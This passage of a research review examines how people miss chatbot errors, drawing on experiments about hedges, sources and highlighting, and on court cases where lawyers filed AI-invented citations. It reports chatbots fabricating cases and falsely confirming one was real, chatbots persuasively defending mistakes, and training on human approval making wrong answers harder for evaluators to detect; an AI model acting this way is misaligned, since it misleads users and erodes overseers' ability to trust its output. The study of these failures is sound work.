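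The drop in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable, because they did not know that its advice was nearly always wrong. With equal gains and losses, answering was the better choice whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right, and people whose past experience with chatbots was good could reasonably have expected better odds than that. Marcoccia and colleagues rule out sensible delegation because the advice was so often wrong, but the experiment measured only what participants did, not what they could have known about the advice.

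The fall in the share of correct answers is a better argument for their view. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, its advice would have replaced only blanks and bad guesses. Instead, some people evidently gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. This is unusual, since earlier research found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

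### Errors inside longer tasks

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a business case that the researchers designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. This comparison does not show what share of the model's errors the consultants caught, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

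Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors throughout longer pieces of work. Their 77 participants, mostly students, had 15 minutes for each task:

- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot insisted on a bad ranking, and on the moon it recommended matches.
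- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, and participants could compare it with the article but could not search the web.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, with web search allowed. The chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices and attractions in other places.

On average, people ranked the survival items worse with the chatbot than without it. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the planted errors remained in each person's final text. They show the scores only as charts of how many people fell into each range and give no average catch rate. An average would be hard to interpret because a writer could leave a false detail out of a summary without recognising it as false, either because she had no room for it or because the chatbot never showed it to her.

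The participants' own accounts are more useful for seeing where the check failed. One participant who kept many of the errors wrote that they had roughly reviewed the chatbot's summary and it seemed basically consistent with the article. This participant had the right source on the screen and compared the two, but not closely enough to find the altered facts, so v was high and d was low in the formula for the catch rate.

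Another participant disagreed with the chatbot's survival ranking, argued with it and ended up convinced. Other messages also raised doubts, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, and people who took their doubts back to it often ended up adopting its answer instead of catching the error. Current models may back down more readily, though Liu and colleagues point out that models sometimes stick to a mistake when challenged.

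People who kept fewer errors tended to read the task before asking the chatbot anything, and to edit what they pasted. These habits may have helped them, or may just be more common among people who were more motivated or knew more about the subject. The instructions probably pushed everyone towards relying on the chatbot, because participants had to use it and the time limits made the tasks hard to finish without it.

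### How far the results carry over

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzle experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The other experiments don't fully represent everyday use either, because their designs differ from it in several ways.

| Experiments | How often the chatbot was wrong | Reward for accuracy | Result |
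|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | On about half of the puzzles | None, or $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer | People followed 58–80% of the wrong answers they saw |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, last three experiments | On nearly every question | None, or $0.10 gained or lost per answer | 76–92% of responses were wrong with AI available, 32–55% without it |
| Liu and colleagues | Planted errors in all three tasks | None beyond a $25 fee | Worse survival rankings with the chatbot; no average catch rate |

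The rewards were tiny, and a lawyer or a patient has far more to lose than 20 cents. People did respond to small payments, so larger ones might make them more careful. But in the film experiments, people who were paid but got no feedback still gave mostly wrong answers. In the puzzle experiment, where people got both, they rejected twice as many errors. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement, although motivated people could also solve the puzzles by thinking harder, which would not help them work out the colour of a turtle in a film they had not seen.

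The researchers also chose questions on which errors were hard to recognise. Shaw and Nave planted the mistakes that come most naturally, and Marcoccia and colleagues looked for details that a model would get wrong and few people would know. When they asked three leading commercial chatbots the film questions in July 2026, the chatbots were often right, and the only question all three got wrong was about a character's car. These results are weak evidence about obvious mistakes, or about experts reading answers in their own field, where k should be higher. They are more relevant to people who ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer.

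How the frequency of errors distorts the results is less clear. A chatbot that is wrong half the time or more gives people many chances to grow suspicious, so they might miss an even larger share of errors in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Feedback would probably help less too. If a chatbot were wrong 5% of the time, about 70% of people would get through seven puzzles without encountering an error, and they would mostly learn from the feedback to trust it.

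## What made errors easier or harder to notice

In the experiments so far, people rejected between a fifth and a little over half of the wrong answers they saw. The rate depended partly on how the answer looked, who was reading it and what the reader had come to expect. Each of these factors can affect a different stage of the check, changing how many errors the reader recognises unaided (k), how often they check (v) or how much they learn from each check (d).

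### Answers that admitted doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether people reject more wrong answers when the text opens by expressing doubt. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers with links, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but generated by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but". The rest of the text stayed the same.

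| Group | Correct when the AI answer was wrong | Correct when the AI answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI answer, never hedged | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| AI answer, impersonal hedge on half | 40.1% | 88.7% |
| AI answer, first-person hedge on half | 47.8% | 90.2% |

When the AI hedged in the first person, the rate at which people rejected its wrong answers rose from about 33% to 48%, and they did not reject more of its right answers. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its answer. These figures are estimates from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

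People without an AI answer still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, probably because they looked things up. They reported using their own internet search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. Many people with AI answers said they had read the linked sources instead, but they clicked on a link for only about a third of the questions. One said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. The AI answer replaced a search that often would have exposed the error, so much of the harm came from people checking less often.

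Hedges partly reversed this. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones must have come from extra checking or thought. A model that hedged mainly when it was wrong could help more.

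The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. People in the first-person group rejected 44% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge, so they may have grown warier of the whole system. The impersonal group rejected 48% of hedged wrong answers but only 33% of unhedged ones, the same rate as the group that never saw a hedge. But first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 without hedges), which gives a company some reason to leave them out.

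Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on a model's answer. In a trivia task where people chose between using the model's answer and looking it up, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they used the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". In the medical experiment, people agreed with about 73% of answers that opened with a first-person hedge. The tasks differ, but the medical answers also followed the hedge with a paragraph of supporting detail, which may have undone much of its effect.

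### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a later study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the supporting detail in AI answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with an AI answer to each question. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers were one sentence long, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. The d′ values below, calculated from the rejection rates, measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

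| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible than the truth. The differences between formats are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

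In this experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The explanations mostly seem to have satisfied people, although in principle they should help readers find errors by giving them more claims to compare with what they know. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

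Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which let readers notice the error without checking another source. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident on three particular questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

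Adding sources was the only change that led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Sources make checking easier, which should raise v, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI answer was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. That difference may only reflect that more careful participants clicked. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people who opened one in these cases still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, so d was low even with good sources.

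People may also check more when somebody is watching. Kim and colleagues found that 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT in an earlier session clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw sources without an explanation. Adding an explanation lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong but raised it by 6.5 points when the AI was right. On those figures, people would be more accurate overall with both sources and an explanation if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

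### Highlighted passages and general warnings

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested highlighting a single doubtful figure in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In one experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about half as long and did equally well on four routine comparisons. For the fifth, the researchers included a car whose cargo space the model tended to understate by giving the figure with the rear seats up. On that comparison, 93% of people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

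The search records suggest that nobody caught the error, so that 47% is probably not a catch rate. People who chose correctly had received correct figures, often because they had worded the question differently or split it into simpler ones. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked for it again, even though it was strangely small for a large car. Afterwards, people who used the AI tool rated its results as no less reliable than the other group rated theirs.

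The second experiment used the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model assigned to each number it wrote. For some of the 120 participants, the tool marked a number in red if that probability was 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable numbers in green.

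The gain from highlighting came largely from more people checking the answer (v). Among people whose first search asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a meaningful follow-up search on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. But the set-up made the error easier to catch, because the red marks fell on the real error and the researchers had arranged for any follow-up search to return correct figures. A check was therefore very likely to reveal the error (d was close to 1). If a model were confident in a wrong answer, the highlighting would not mark the error.

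Highlighting helped less when people had nothing to check the advice against. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. A search engine was little use for either task. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic problems, people who saw doubtful words highlighted stuck with their own answer more often when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to ignore more good advice, though that change was not statistically significant. Advice that hinted at an answer without stating it had a similar effect and took people longer to work through.

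A third group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice, and on the logic problems this group was the best at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the share of good advice that people adopted by the share of bad advice they adopted, so a ratio of 1 means that they could not tell the two apart. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly. On the jars, the reminder made people give the advice less weight (p = 0.03) without making them more selective. No group's accuracy after the advice differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice. Each person had only two problems of each kind, so the result for the logic problems needs repeating.

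Other tests found warnings less effective. Kıyak and colleagues, whose study is summarised in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, found that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In the same review, Spearing and colleagues found that measures drawing attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A permanent notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

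### Knowing the subject and knowing chatbots

Two kinds of knowledge could help readers catch errors at different stages. Readers who know the subject can recognise an error unaided and make sense of a source, which should raise k and d. Knowing where chatbots fail can help readers decide which answers to check, which should raise v for the answers most likely to be wrong.

Evidence that subject knowledge helps people notice errors is limited, partly because researchers usually choose questions that participants can't answer. In the medical experiment, some people said they had disagreed with the AI because its answer clashed with what they knew. But in the search-button experiment by Yazan and colleagues, greater familiarity with the topic was associated with lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. People can feel familiar with a topic without knowing the fact in question. The planted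 errors were also common misconceptions, which people who know a little about a topic may be especially likely to have encountered.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined lessons that describe the kinds of question a model often gets wrong. An earlier attempt to teach such patterns had not made people more accurate at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong test, because someone may know not to trust an answer and still be unable to find the right one. When they asked people to predict whether a model would succeed or fail, the lessons helped. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail improved how people checked and relied on the system in three kinds of task.

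Specific knowledge of a model's weak points has better experimental support than familiarity with the subject, but mainly as a guide to when to be suspicious. None of these studies compared the two directly. General experience with chatbots is also different from knowing their weak points. Most of the 16 people who thought aloud in Kim and colleagues' study believed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. The three who strongly disagreed all knew a lot about language models, but the study did not show that they caught more errors.

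Attitudes matter as well as knowledge. People who trusted AI more checked less in the search-button experiment and followed more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Enjoying effortful thought might help. Bo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who settle for a good-enough answer are more likely to rely too much on AI than those who weigh every option.

Lessons about models' weak points may become harder to write as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least one time in three, leaving out one type with no correct answers. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. A person taught to watch for that one type would have had no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

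### Earlier errors and rare ones

Readers also learn from the mistakes they have already seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it produced the diagram they needed.

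The average bid was $0.27 after one error in the demonstration, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants noticed the errors but lowered their bids only modestly. If they expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, their chance of winning was 90% after one error and 50% after five. That difference was worth 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may not have expected the same success rate.

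Bids were $0.23 after the tool failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 after it failed on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The researchers had expected easy failures to put people off more, because a tool that can't draw three connected boxes looks unpredictable. Bids don't measure how often people catch errors. A lower bid means that people use the tool less and so receive fewer outputs (N in the formula), but it does not show that they inspect those outputs any better.

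People may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this pattern in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, and call it the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that searchers give up sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, which raises their cutoff but doesn't change how well they can distinguish targets from other items (d′).

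An invented example shows how large the second effect could be. A reader has a d′ of 2, far higher than that of the participants in the puzzle experiments, and sets her cutoff to make as few mistakes as possible, counting false rejections and missed errors equally.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers she rejects | Right answers she rejects | Errors acted on, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
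| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 34 |

She is equally perceptive in both rows and behaves sensibly in both. When only one answer in twenty is wrong, a faint suspicion is usually a false alarm, so she ignores it. Her catch rate falls by more than half, although she acts on fewer errors. If missing an error were much more serious than rejecting a correct answer, she should lower her cutoff for rejecting answers and accept more false alarms.

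The idea that better language models lower the catch rate by making errors rarer is an inference. None of the experiments on rejecting wrong answers varied how often the chatbot was wrong while keeping everything else the same. The car comparison comes closest to the everyday situation, since the planted error followed four comparisons that the tool usually got right, and nobody who saw it checked. But no group in that experiment saw errors more often, so it can't show that rarity was the cause. Visual search is also an imperfect model for reading, because a luggage screener knows that her job is to find weapons, while someone asking a chatbot about cars is trying to choose a car rather than find errors.

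### Arguing with the model

A reader who suspects an error may question the chatbot about it. In a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group staff, a language model responded with more persuasion when professionals challenged its output. The chatbot in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also defended its mistakes, but the researchers had instructed it to. The consulting study gives no catch rate, because the model's replies don't show how many people gave in.

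Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models changed their answer when a user challenged it or simply asked again. Some participants in their own study treated such changes as a warning sign. A changed answer is useful evidence of an error only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

The way companies train models may be one source of persuasive wrong answers. In a common method, people compare or rate answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to favour long, detailed explanations, which probably helps explain why chatbots give them so readily. In their experiment, such explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

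In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers harder for human evaluators to detect. The people who rate answers in training, like other readers, can judge only by what looks right to them. They reward the errors they miss as if they were correct answers, and training then makes errors of that kind more common. The study tested models of that time, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in current ones. Where the effect occurs, k falls even if the error rate e stays the same, and readers act on more errors.

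## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Most people in the experiments lost little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and some had no good way to look up the right one. Lawyers who use a chatbot for research are much better placed to catch its mistakes. They know how to find a court decision, and a citation normally gives the volume and page where it appears. A lawyer with access to a legal database can usually check in minutes whether a case exists.

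In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment about false citations, the judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty. One of the sources they listed, the National Archives' collection of judgments, is free online. Penalties for putting false cases before an English court range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings, and deliberate deception can be a crime.

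In the catch-rate formula, these conditions should make lawyers likely to check citations (high v), likely to detect an invented case when they check (high d), and unlikely to use an error they have recognised (high r). Court records can't give a catch rate, but they show in unusual detail how checking failed, because judges often questioned lawyers who had filed invented citations and published what each had done.

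### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an international flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline.

The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how the lawyers came to file invented citations. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in state courts. His firm's legal database, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

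He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it gave a general answer that supported this but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. In all the research prompts in the order, he asked for support for the argument and never whether it was right.

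Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in Fastcase. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the six invented decisions, and could not find it. He told the judge that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." His testimony does not make clear whether he searched for it before filing the brief on 1 March 2023 or only before sending the court a copy of the supposed decision in April.

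Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look at any of the cases. The two lawyers later received several warnings.

| Date in 2023 | Warning | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases | LoDuca forwarded the report unread; Schwartz read it; neither withdrew the brief |
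| 11 and 12 April | The judge ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions | On 25 April they filed copies or excerpts of eight, including the six invented ones, and said they could not find the ninth |
| 4 May | The judge ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him | On 25 May they admitted that ChatGPT had invented cases |

The text the lawyers filed in April contained many signs that the cases were invented. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about missing a flight. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish" and said that reading only the opening passages would have revealed the problem. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

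Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of 25 May implied that the reply had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In a declaration on 6 June, he said he asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. If the June account is true, the reply could not have affected his decision to file, because the court already had the brief and the copies. The judge treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

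LoDuca did not check (v). Schwartz's failure is harder to classify. He did check *Varghese*, and his search gave him the right evidence. On his own account, he did not recognise the error (d) because he believed that a chatbot could not invent a case, so he blamed the search. The judge accepted that poor research alone would not have been bad faith, but found that by 25 April Schwartz knew of facts making it highly probable that the case did not exist, and had "consciously avoided confirming that fact". By then his failure was closer to r, because he had good reason to think the case was false and submitted it anyway.

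Searching for an invented case exposes it only if the reader takes an empty result as a sign that the case does not exist. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

### Lawyers who left the check to each other

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned three lawyers over five false citations in two routine motions. None of the three had looked the citations up. They worked for Butler Snow, a large firm defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. A partner revising the motions had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two legal points and added what it gave him.

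A colleague drafted, signed and filed the motions. He checked the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors but not for accuracy, because he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. The head of their practice group did not review one motion. He skimmed the other, mainly its facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes, knowing that the partner had already reviewed it. He told the court that his group expected whoever added a citation to make sure it was right.

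Extra readers protect a filing only if they check its citations separately. If three lawyers each had a 50% chance of checking, independently of the others, one filing in eight would go out unchecked, but if each left the check to another, every filing would.

Unlike Schwartz, the partner had received clear warnings. In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* order, Butler Snow had emailed all its lawyers that a language model's output could look perfectly researched yet be wholly wrong. The firm's policy required them to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results fully. The partner admitted that he knew the firm restricted AI use and had not complied.

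The legal points were correct, and the firm later found real cases to support them. The partner may have failed to check partly because a lawyer who is sure of the law can easily come to see the citation as a formality. The judge called the outcome "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions on that basis, since doing so would encourage other confident lawyers to skip the check.

In *Ayinde*, lawyers kept relying on a colleague after a warning. A trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council over temporary housing. The law centre that had instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's lawyer wrote that he could not find the cases, the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but received none. It then sent the council a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors". The supervising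 solicitor's only changes were to replace "me" and "I" with "we".

The law centre had been given reason to doubt the citations, but it asked the person who had supplied them, much as Schwartz asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*. It could have checked them independently by searching the National Archives' website. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

*Ayinde* is not a proven case of chatbot error. The barrister denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court of Justice thought that either she had cited false cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

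The judges also dealt with *Al-Haroun*, in which the client had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor relied on it without checking the authorities, and the judges referred the solicitor to his regulator, according to *Law and error*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

### Errors that a quick search misses

A chatbot can also cite a real case for a point the case does not support. A search will find the case, so the lawyer has to read it to discover the error. In *Mata*, the two cases that Schwartz found in Fastcase existed. But the judge concluded that the real cases in the brief, except for one decision and part of another, did not support the points the lawyers had cited them for.

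One invented citation in *Johnson v. Dunn* was to *United States v. Baker*, supposedly about broad rights to obtain evidence before trial. A real decision has that name, but it is in a different volume and concerns a criminal sentence. Somebody who searched only for the name could have found that decision and assumed the citation was correct.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database, collects decisions in which courts found or implied that somebody had relied on invented or otherwise false AI output. Many filings contain several kinds of error. For *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, an Arizona case with a January 2026 decision, the database lists three invented cases, five false quotations and six misdescribed cases. A lawyer who checked only whether each case existed could have removed the three invented cases and still filed the other errors.

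Trusted research services can also introduce errors. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from the same month, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. According to Charlotin's summary, the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a subscription legal service, and denied sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. This mistake is easier to excuse than Schwartz's because the judges in *Ayinde* had listed the databases of reputable legal publishers among the sources lawyers should use to check AI output. A lawyer who gets a citation from such a service may reasonably think she has already checked it.

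Legal publishers now build language models into their research tools. Many of these tools first search real documents and give the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They tested earlier versions of the tools, so the rates may be different now.

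The range describes how often the tools gave lawyers something false (e). At those rates, a lawyer who asked 100 questions would get between 17 and 33 answers containing a hallucination. She would act on two or three of them if she caught 90% of the errors, and on 12 to 23 if she caught 30%. Magesh and colleagues' figures don't show what share of the errors lawyers catch.

### Which lawyers, and how they explained it

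Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases worldwide by 17 May 2026, but most of them probably do not involve lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed the US cases in the database in October 2025 and found 114 involving lawyers or paralegals and 160 involving people who represented themselves. A later batch of 50 decisions, mostly from the US and dated 9 to 23 January 2026, has a similar split.

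| 50 decisions in Charlotin's database, January 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Person representing themselves | 28 |
| Lawyer, including one prosecutor | 22 |
| Contained invented material | 47 |
| Contained misdescribed material | 17 |
| Contained both | 16 |

The mix of errors may reflect what courts notice as much as what chatbots produce. Misdescribed cases take longer to find, so they are probably undercounted. The database may also include some false citations that did not come from a chatbot. For 44 of the 50 decisions, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied", and he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

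Pfefferkorn looked up the 129 firms and other legal offices behind the 114 lawyers' cases. Half were solo practices, 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers acted for plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and for defendants in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT was named in 18 of them, and tools from Westlaw, an established legal publisher, in six.

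These percentages do not show that lawyers in small firms catch fewer errors. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and nobody knows how many lawyers in firms of each size use chatbots for research. If 90% of the lawyers who use them worked in small firms, those lawyers would account for about 90% of the cases even if everyone were equally careful. Similarly, ChatGPT's share may only reflect its popularity among lawyers who use chatbots.

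Pfefferkorn, citing an article in the news outlet 404 Media, reports that lawyers struggled with heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and knowing how far to trust colleagues and support staff. In many of the cases she analysed, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. The law centre in *Ayinde* told the court it had little money and a very large caseload. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed her account of her supervision.

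Nearly all of these are reasons for not checking, so they point to a low v, as in the workplace surveys, rather than to checks that misled the lawyer. Some of the explanations are probably true, but lawyers often gave them to a judge who was deciding how to punish them, so they had a reason to claim ignorance rather than admit indifference. Judges did not always believe them. Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience in litigation, testified that he thought "F.3d", the standard abbreviation for a series of federal court reports, meant "federal district, third department", and the judge found this not credible.

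### Whether warnings and penalties worked

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recalled hoping in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. By May 2025 he thought that hope had been naive. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reported that Charlotin had identified 149 cases by 8 June 2025, 39 of them in May alone. Less than a year later the total was 1,455, almost ten times as many.

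The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* concluded that time was quickly showing that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents". She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that she thought the failure of the firm's own warnings and controls showed "the need for more than a fine and reprimand".

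The rising number of false citations lawyers file doesn't by itself show that penalties were too weak, although they may have been. The number depends on how many citations chatbots give lawyers, how many of those are false, and how many of the false ones lawyers catch. In this hypothetical example, lawyers become much more careful but still file twice as many false citations.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
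|---|---|---|
| Citations that chatbots give lawyers (N) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that are false (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of false citations that lawyers catch (c) | 90% | 96% |
| False citations filed | 100 | 200 |

The number of known false citations could rise faster than the number filed. If lawyers filed 100 false citations one year and 200 in a later year, and courts and opposing lawyers found 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the number on record would go from 20 to 120. Charlotin's database also grows when people send him cases, some of which may be old. A falling count would not prove that lawyers had become more careful, because better models might have invented fewer cases.

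Warnings did not reach or persuade everyone. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases entered the database after the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on AI tools in July 2024. In England, regulators and professional bodies had published guidance from October 2023, and the barrister in *Ayinde* said she knew that AI was "not a reliable source".

Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. These repeats are weak evidence that punishment failed, because a lawyer might have filed several faulty documents before a court objected to any of them.

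Butler Snow's record is more encouraging, though it doesn't show that the firm's lawyers were good at catching chatbot errors. After the Alabama judge questioned its lawyers, the firm paid 28 lawyers from another firm to check its team's earlier filings in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them, going back to April 2023. They examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases and no real cases that were irrelevant to the point. But all five lawyers whose filings were under review said they had never otherwise used a public chatbot to find citations for a court. If the firm's warnings helped, it may have been by keeping lawyers away from chatbots (lower N) rather than by making them check more (higher v).

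Courts have also applied severe penalties too inconsistently to show what such penalties would achieve. Of the 22 decisions in the January batch that involved lawyers, five ended in a warning, one of them with an order to hire local counsel. Only two led to a fine or an order to pay costs, although some cases were still open.

A better test would compare random samples of filings from before and after a new rule, in courts that adopted it and courts that did not. Researchers could try this with one state's rules, mentioned by UNC Law Library, on verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". They would also need to know how many of the filings involved AI, since a rule that only discouraged lawyers from using AI would still reduce the number of invented cases.

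## Programmers who accepted insecure or faulty code

Programmers most often check code by running it, but insecure code usually runs, does what the programmer asked for, and passes tests with ordinary inputs. It fails when somebody attacks it. Running the code therefore gives less warning than a lawyer gets from searching for an invented case and finding nothing. Programmers may check nearly every suggestion (high v in the catch-rate formula) with a test that seldom reveals this kind of error (low d).

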